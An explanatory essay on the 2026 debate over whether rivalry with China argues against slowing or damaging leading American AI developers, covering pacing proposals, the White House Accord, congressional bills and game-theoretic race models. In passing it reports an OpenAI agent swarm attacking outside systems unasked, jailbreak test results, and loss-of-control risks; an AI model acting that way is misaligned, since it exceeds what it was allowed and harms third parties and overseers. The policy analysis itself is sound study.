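# Does competition with China count against slowing or damaging leading Western AI developers?

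## What the dispute is about

A handful of American companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. In 2026 the heads of the leading American companies began asking for a slower pace because they doubted that safety work could keep up with the systems they were building. The main objection in Washington was that slowing the American companies, or damaging one of them, would let a Chinese company backed by an authoritarian government take the lead.

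People who press this objection usually expect advanced AI to decide who holds military and economic power. If they are right, the first country to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead so large that no rival can resist its holder. They argue that it would be better for a democracy to have that advantage. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), accepts much of this argument even while campaigning for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping altogether would be a mistake, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

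Others reply that the race itself is a main cause of the danger. In what is usually called a race dynamic, each company speeds up and cuts its testing short because it fears that its rival will get there first. One of them may then end up with a system that nobody controls, and the company's nationality would hardly matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the present contest for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

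Both sides can accept that a Chinese lead could be dangerous and that haste could be too. They disagree mostly about how much risk each adds and how much a given slowdown would shrink the American lead.

### Terms

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Analysts measure one side's lead either in months of model progress (roughly, how long the follower needs to match what the leader has today) or as a ratio of computing power. The two measures can differ a good deal, so a claim that America is ahead is not very informative unless it says by which measure and by how much.

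The US government tries to protect the American lead with export controls, mainly limits on selling AI chips to China, which reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers. Those developers can make up for some of the shortage by distillation, in which they put a great many questions to a stronger American model and train their own model on the answers. This is a cheap way to catch up, but it requires a leading model to learn from, which is one reason the effect of an American slowdown on Chinese progress isn't obvious.

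Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If that fails badly enough, the result could be loss of control, in which AI systems pursue unintended goals and people cannot stop them. Much of the worry in 2026 was about one route to it, recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better AI models. Amodei treats this as a spectrum. It runs from chores that labs have given AI for years, such as writing code to filter data, to what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He wrote that AI could not yet do this but might soon be able to.

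Slowing down can mean either pausing or pacing. A pause, or moratorium, completely halts development of more capable models for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. Pacing means deliberately developing them more slowly than developers could. Amodei wants pacing and opposes a pause.

### Three kinds of measure

Politicians and executives tend to talk about slowing American AI as though it were a single policy. It is at least three.

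A common rule limits the speed of every developer it covers. The nearest American example is a provision in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress released in early December 2026. It would let CAISI, an AI standards and testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), no earlier bill had dealt with pacing directly.

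One developer's restraint means that a company limits itself while its rivals carry on. In a current example, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports both steps, and Amodei's statement that the delay was not caused by a safety incident.

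Damaging a developer is different again. It means weakening one company in particular, for example through a government blacklisting, a ruinous lawsuit or sabotage. Whoever does the damage may have no interest in slowing AI. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused, despite pressure, to remove protections on its technology. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) contrasts that refusal with the White House's general commitment to deregulation.

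An argument against one of these may not apply to another. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, which is also American, and six months ahead of the best Chinese company. A rule that delays every American developer by three months cuts the American lead from six months to three. If A alone waits three months, B becomes the leader and the American lead falls only to four months. The lead would still be four months if A waited longer or if a lawsuit bankrupted it. A rule that delayed the American developers and the Chinese company equally would leave the lead at six months.

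So the objection about China is strongest against a long common rule that binds only American developers. It is much weaker against a rule that covers China too, where the hard problem is checking that Chinese developers comply. If a single company holds back, America falls back relative to China by at most the gap between the first American developer and the second. That gap seems to be small. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's judgement that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that waits mainly gives up its place among its American rivals, and perhaps some influence over how they behave.

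Damage to A has the same effect on the lead in this example, but a company that chooses to wait can use the time for safety work. A company fighting a blacklisting has no such time, and its customers may go to a less careful competitor. Someone could therefore consistently oppose the blacklisting of Anthropic and support a speed limit on the whole industry. Likewise, evidence that the blacklisting does harm is not, without further argument, evidence against a speed limit.

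The sum assumes that everyone else keeps going at the same speed, but they might not. B could ease off once A slows, or speed up to take advantage. The Chinese company might also slow down if it relies on distilling A's models.

### From the pause letter to the White House Accord

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading labs carried on. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the extra months well. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so studying them for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology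 by experimenting on bacteria. He considered current models well worth studying.

The next well-known letter came from employees of leading AI companies, 1,134 of whom published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the tools to exist in case the technology advanced too fast for its developers to keep up.

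Amodei went further in September. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access of the kind an employee has. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and of the training behind them.
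2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance. In his November essay Amodei named China as the partner and added that the United States should hold the line on export controls.

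Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, letting in outside evaluators. This doesn't slow development by itself, but competitors have little reason to rely on a promise to slow down if no outsider can check it. The second and third steps are shared rules, and only the third would cover Chinese developers.

Amodei also claimed that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. That claim is nearly all of what is in dispute, and Amodei is an interested party. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

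The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call.

The government did not. President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed a slowdown on grounds of competition with China, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence. What came out of the White House instead was an agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies, on the same day, to use in place of "artificial intelligence".)

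Trump signed the Accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
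- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. None of these commitments limits how fast anyone may develop a more capable model. The Accord has no legal force, although its text leaves open that Congress or regulators might later write the measures into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

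### The November outline and the bills in Congress

The politics shifted in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. They take control in January 2027. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which outlined a federal law on frontier AI based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the first, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The law would also let the government block risky training.

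The speed limit is the most specific proposal of the five. A developer that produced a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, though Amodei, its chief executive, thinks about 60 would be right for the industry. The gap gives some idea of how much more a developer will accept under a common rule than alone. The Straits Times attributed the difference to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. Amodei called the 14-day period an experiment and said it might grow. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for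 detecting misuse.

Some critics reject the reasoning altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of models remain before humans lose the ability to stop them, and calculated that waiting 14 days for each would delay that moment by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Supporters of that position call it SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

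*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that on a single day Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits. By then Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

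The three bills differ in how much they would bind developers, according to a comparison Hashim and colleagues published on 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Besides limiting capability growth, it would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. It is also the only one with a Republican backer. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is moving.

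All three bills are American, and so is the law that Amodei outlined. Without a matching agreement with Beijing, any limit they set on the speed of AI development would be a common rule for American developers that did not bind Chinese ones, and the argument about China applies most directly to rules of this kind. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, noted that any AI legislation will also have to survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Meanwhile, the White House's SI ("super intelligence") Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to meet one part of the Accord by hiring outside safety auditors.

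## Why a Chinese lead is thought dangerous, and how strong the argument is

American politicians usually put the case against a slowdown in a sentence or two. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI it will fall behind everywhere, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts. Statements this short leave out most of the reasoning. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

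1. Slowing or damaging a leading American developer shrinks the American lead over China.
2. China would use the opening to catch up or pull ahead.
3. A lead in AI models turns into military or political power.
4. That power would be much worse for humanity in the Chinese government's hands than in American ones.
5. This harm outweighs the safety gained by going slower.

The first premise is largely a matter of measurement, the second depends on what Chinese companies and officials do, and the fifth compares two dangers. Premises 3 and 4 make the argument urgent, because without them a Chinese lead would be little more than a commercial setback for some American companies.

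Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct a similar argument in order to attack it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) They distinguish a selfish version from a moral one. In the selfish version, a country should race because its own security depends on who builds AGI first, so it's enough to show that losing would be bad for that country. The moral version has to show that one country's victory would be much better for the world. Premise 4 belongs to the moral version, and some objections to that premise don't refute the selfish version.

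### Anthropic's two scenarios and Amodei's limit

The fullest statement of the case is *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would probably profit from the tighter export controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports that the paper recommends. That interest is a reason for caution about the paper's claims, though they are more specific than most.

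Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, the US government has cracked down on chip smuggling, on Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres and on distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When American labs release a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to secure their computer networks, set international rules and bargain with Beijing from a strong position.

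In the second scenario, the government has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China has adopted them faster across its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers have breached critical infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI from their data centres to much of the developing world. Anthropic writes in its introduction about China overtaking America, but in this scenario China's models are still slightly worse. So the company thinks near parity would itself be dangerous.

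Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking a Chinese lead dangerous. A government that controls a model with a new military ability, for example in autonomous targeting or in coordinating swarms of drones, could field it "in weeks, not years". Better AI would also speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in AI would spread to other technologies. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that need. Finally, Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety measures and make both governments reluctant to regulate.

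Amodei made a shorter version of the argument in September, when he called for a slowdown. In the central passage, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that if the projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

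Amodei therefore put a limit on his own proposal, saying that a slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow by more than that, Amodei argued, Chinese projects that keep going at full speed will pull ahead. He thus treats the danger from China as a reason to limit a slowdown, but not as a reason to refuse one. How many months of slowdown this allows depends on how one measures the lead.

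### Does a better model give power over other countries?

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on, but he objects that Amodei goes from "China might lead in AI" to "China could dominate democracies" without explaining how the first would bring about the second. Different countries can be ahead in different areas, such as benchmark scores, cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics, autonomous weapons and factory automation. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it is a concrete difference in what one side can do to the other. An example would be Chinese cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that the United States could not detect, counter or recover from.

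Anthropic has a fairly good answer for that case. Its Mythos Preview model, which it released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used those bugs to break into systems before anyone fixed them. A lead of a few months might be enough, because an intruder already inside a power company's network can stay there after the other side catches up.

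So Bauschard's objection narrows premise 3. The premise is plausible for abilities that let the first user do lasting damage quickly, such as finding unknown security flaws. It is much less plausible for a higher place on a general leaderboard, which is what people often mean when they say one country is winning.

#### The best model or the widest use

Power also depends on things other than models. Bauschard points out that someone has to mine the minerals for AI-driven drones, build the factories and train the engineers. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), written for the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, Klaassen and McDonald argue that using AI widely matters more in most sectors than having the best model. They think China may already be years ahead in adoption. It has more industrial robots at work than the rest of the world combined, and 72% of people there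 say they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. They argue that safety testing and public oversight help the West, because people who distrust AI will resist using it.

Anthropic calls model intelligence the most important front of the competition, but concedes that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. Parrack likewise stresses how much compute a country has for running AI workers across its economy and, if necessary, its military (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

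If they are right, a slowdown at the frontier harms the United States less than it seems to. A rule that delays the training of the next model does not stop hospitals, factories or the armed forces from making better use of the current one. This weakens the argument about economic power. But China might turn a small lead in models into weapons more quickly than the United States could, because it has about 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million, by Klaassen and McDonald's figures.

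Klaassen and McDonald also concede that small differences may be decisive in certain military uses. They assume the leader's models will be only marginally better, which was reasonable in January 2026 but is less safe now that AI is speeding up AI research.

#### A decisive advantage

In its most alarming form, premise 3 is that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2014, meant an advantage great enough for "complete world domination". Proponents argue that the leader could gain it through recursive self-improvement. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, was an influential early statement of this view. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Aschenbrenner says that during a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead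 of only months could mean the difference between roughly human-level and substantially superhuman AI.

If AI research became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. The leading side could then use its AI to develop weapons, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and keep everyone else behind permanently.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and whom Sam Roggeveen quotes at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts this. Wang argues that Chinese labs are behind, but not by years. If American labs built superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow soon after, and the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage were immediately decisive. By the same reasoning, if a Chinese lab moved slightly ahead, American labs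 would be close behind. A narrow gap makes it harder for either country to dominate the other, though people usually cite it as a reason for alarm.

Roggeveen argues that it would have mattered enormously if Nazi Germany had built the atomic bomb first, but that coming second, third or fourth made less difference during the Cold War. How much a lead in AI matters therefore depends partly on whether the two countries are already in a struggle for survival or in a long contest for influence.

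Nuclear weapons are also the main obstacle to any one country dominating the others. A country with a large AI lead still could not dictate terms to a rival that could destroy its cities. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed case that AI could remove this obstacle. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must prevent it from launching on warning, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, hit its silos, and shoot down any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that most of this is possible but ruinously expensive.

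Missile defence shows how that could change. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor cost $100,000, the defender would spend a tenth as much. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford constellations of radar satellites that spot submarines by their wakes, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

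In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two foreign-policy researchers argue that even a first strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would change little. The remaining 5% could still do the United States terrible damage, and few leaders would take that risk without a certainty that AI cannot give them. The United States has a large arsenal too, so a Chinese leader would face the same problem.

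Pimpale's account also offers little support for the fear that a few months' delay would be fatal. Satellite constellations and fleets of interceptors take years to build, and the other side can see some of the work. The weaker country could respond by adding silos and submarines, sabotaging the leader's AI projects or seeking a treaty, although Pimpale thinks it would eventually lose the arms contest and the leader would have little reason to sign a treaty. A country would need to stay well ahead for years to finish these systems despite such responses.

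The doubts about a decisive advantage therefore seriously weaken the argument. A short Chinese lead would threaten world domination only if both AI and weapons advanced extremely fast. This can't be ruled out, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept, in their conversation with Rodriguez, that a very fast takeoff could create dangerous periods before other states had time to adapt. But people who expect such speed have the strongest reasons to worry about losing control of AI, since nobody would have much time to check what the new systems were doing.

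If the winner gains no decisive advantage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the losers can catch up and can resist the winner together. Lesser harms remain. Winter-Levy says nuclear deterrence does not rule out coercion. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, worry that if China drew level with the United States and expected to fall behind again, Xi Jinping might feel he had to act on Taiwan now or never. They compare this with Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941.

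That is a reasonable fear, but a large American lead could produce the same pressure. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed American companies were close to AGI. Prasad and Welch want the United States to stay well ahead as a deterrent. That might work, but a Chinese leader who expected the gap to keep growing would still have some reason to act early.

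### How much worse would Chinese control be?

If a lead does bring power, the argument still depends on premise 4, that it matters a great deal who holds that power. Anthropic's best evidence for this is how the Chinese government already uses the technology. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not have managed. Anthropic adds that China exports such tools, and that rulers elsewhere use them to stifle dissent.

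*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism concerns how a country treats its own people, while other countries should ask whether it is aggressive. The paper also argues that treating China as an enemy could cause the conflict that everyone wants to avoid. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side arms for defence and the other sees this as preparation to attack.

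This objection is weak against the moral version of premise 4. More than a billion people live in China, and a government that could repress them forever without needing anyone's cooperation would be a disaster for humanity even if it never invaded another country. The objection is stronger against the selfish version, which requires a threat to Americans.

The repression argument has a different weakness, which is that a government doesn't need the world's best model to watch its own citizens. In Anthropic's second scenario, China does harm with models slightly worse than America's. People in Xinjiang are affected by how good Chinese AI is, and it makes little difference to them whether American AI is two months or six months ahead. Repression is therefore a better argument for export controls, which hold back Chinese AI directly, than for faster AI development in America. If Chinese labs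 rely on copying American models, as Anthropic says they do, faster American progress might even give them better tools sooner.

#### Safety practice in the two countries

Some evidence supports Amodei's claim that Chinese developers would be more careless about safety. Anthropic reports that only three of thirteen top Chinese labs published any safety evaluation results in 2025. When CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs have also often released models as open weights, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, although Anthropic thinks the labs are now moving away from this.

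These figures are mostly about misuse. They show that criminals could get help more easily from a Chinese model, which is serious, but a model's willingness to refuse bad requests is weak evidence of whether its developer could control a far more capable system. The American record on control isn't reassuring. Shultz calls the claim that American companies are carefully preventing misalignment "patently untrue", and notes that OpenAI disclosed six more examples of concerning behaviour by its models within days of Amodei's essay. Amodei wrote in that essay that less severe incidents resembling the OpenAI swarm's attacks had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American developers may well be more careful than Chinese ones, but the evidence does not show that they are careful enough for the difference to be decisive.

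#### An AI that nobody controls

Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that a government could control it and use it as a weapon.

Amodei can answer that he allowed for China either losing control of its AI or keeping control and dominating others. Both would be bad. But the United States could also do either, so the case for an American lead depends on how the two countries differ.

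Let D be how much worse the world would be with advanced AI under Chinese control than under American control, and let c be the chance that whoever builds it can control it. If c is the same for both countries, the expected harm from China building it first is c × D. A 90% chance of control therefore leaves nearly all of the danger, while a 30% chance leaves less than a third. If Chinese developers are less careful, their greater chance of losing control adds to the expected harm. If racing lowers c for both sides, it also reduces the value of winning.

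So the possibility of an uncontrolled AI reduces the weight of premise 4 but doesn't refute it. The reduction is large for anyone who is pessimistic about alignment.

#### Could Americans abuse the same power?

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has called America the superhero and China the supervillain in the contest over AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), on Senator Jim Banks' website. Premise 4 makes a weaker claim, but it still requires American leaders to be much less likely than Chinese leaders to misuse overwhelming power.

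Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat misuse as a catastrophic risk whoever wins the race, because a small group in control of AGI could use it to dominate the world. Anthropic's point about repression also applies to the United States. If AI frees a Chinese president from depending on people to carry out his orders, it does the same for an American one. Amodei recognised the problem in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His main worry about autonomous weapons, The Decoder reported, was that they would leave too few "fingers on the button". He also wanted democracies to avoid using AI in ways that made them more like their autocratic adversaries. Shultz objects that only the United States now relies on AI for military dominance, and points to its war with Iran.

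Other governments also have reason to worry about an American lead. *Please don't win the AI race* contains a thought experiment with the positions reversed, in which China's public models are about six months ahead, informants report far better ones in secret development, and Beijing refuses to discuss AI governance. A promise that China meant no harm would reassure few Americans. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes ways to make an American promise more believable, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how models behave, or changing the rules on war powers.

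Defenders of premise 4 can reply that the question is whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one. American voters can remove a government, and courts and newspapers can obstruct one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also note that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. That single case, under leaders long dead, does not guarantee restraint now, and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic suggests that a government may push hard against private limits on its use of AI. Still, it is hard to believe that the two systems are equally dangerous, because being able to lose an election makes a government safer, other things being equal.

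The possibility of American abuse therefore weakens the moral version of premise 4 but does not refute it. The difference between living under American and Chinese power is smaller than the difference between freedom and tyranny. The selfish version is largely unaffected, since most Americans would rather live under American than Chinese power even if they trusted neither.

### Accepting the danger and still wanting to slow down

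Amodei believes all this about China and still supports a slowdown. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down is "absolutely correct". With his September limit, he tries to account for that argument by keeping the slowdown smaller than the lead over China.

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly because every month of it would matter for safety, and he feared that two sides in a tight race would abandon caution. Anthropic says much the same about neck-and-neck competition. On this view, one of the main reasons to want a lead is that it gives the leader time to be careful. A leader who uses none of that time for safety work gets the military advantage but loses the safety benefit.

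American labs could also stay ahead without working faster. Anthropic's good scenario differs from its bad one mainly in whether Washington enforces controls on chips and distillation. Someone who fears a Chinese lead could support all of those controls and still favour using part of the extra time for testing.

Some hawks reject even this. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model that everybody else builds on. He thinks pacing threatens both, and that China is already ahead on the second, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. But his complaint about open weights mostly concerns inspection and release rules, since no developer can recall a model that anyone may copy. A law could slow the training of new frontier models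 without settling what those rules should be.

Others accept the danger and want to go much further than Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts and policy at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and the CCP seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

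## Game theory: when two rival states race or pause

Lifland's plan to pause first and then bargain works only if the Chinese government would rather join a pause than exploit it. Opponents of a slowdown generally assume China would exploit it. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like this, in which each side's best move depends on what the other side does. A modeller lists each player's options, gives every outcome a payoff (a number for how much the player values it) and looks for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player could do better by changing only its own.

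Modellers have to invent most of the payoffs, so no model can settle whether China would race. The models are useful for working out what a government would have to believe for racing or pausing to be sensible.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Suppose the United States and China can each either race or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept. If both countries hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The United States then does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

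This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is worth very little here, because each side would want to break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this game is the wrong model. They assume for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that a country about to build it would then face three dangers. A rival might attack its data centres before it finished. The country might lose control of the system. And the few people who controlled the system would have enough power to end democracy at home. A country that took these dangers seriously would not want to race against a rival that was holding back.

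In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone is worth 2, a mutual race is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. Racing is still the best reply to racing, since 1 is more than 0, but holding back is now the best reply to holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, and to reach the better one, each player must be confident enough that the other will hold back.

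Let q be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if 10q is greater than 2q + (1 − q), which means q must exceed one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold is this low partly because being left behind is only one point worse than a mutual race. If being left behind is worth −10, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner fears, q must exceed 58%.

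Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could knowingly take a terrible risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. Suppose they also think a Chinese superintelligence would be as disastrous as losing control of their own, whether or not China controlled it. A government that cares only about its own survival would build. If an agreement cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would choose not to.

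Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from their starting payoffs towards a trust dilemma by lowering the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the rival does. This is true only because racing and holding back are now tied at 3 when the rival holds back. When the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and holding back 0. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, and a government has a reason to prefer restraint only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint.

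They warn against putting much weight on the particular numbers and argue that cooperation has further benefits, which would break the tie. They take no stand on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race no matter what. They consider that case unrealistic, partly because one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow.

Racing alone may be worth less than it seems, partly because it could start a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count planes and missiles but have no good way of measuring AI capability, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. A state falling behind might also hand nuclear launch decisions to AI systems, as the Soviet Union partly automated its own with the "dead hand" system. These dangers would affect the leader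 in the race as well as the follower.

### Giving up safety to get ahead

In these games a country either races or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presented the first formal model of an AI race, in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. The teams could be companies or countries.

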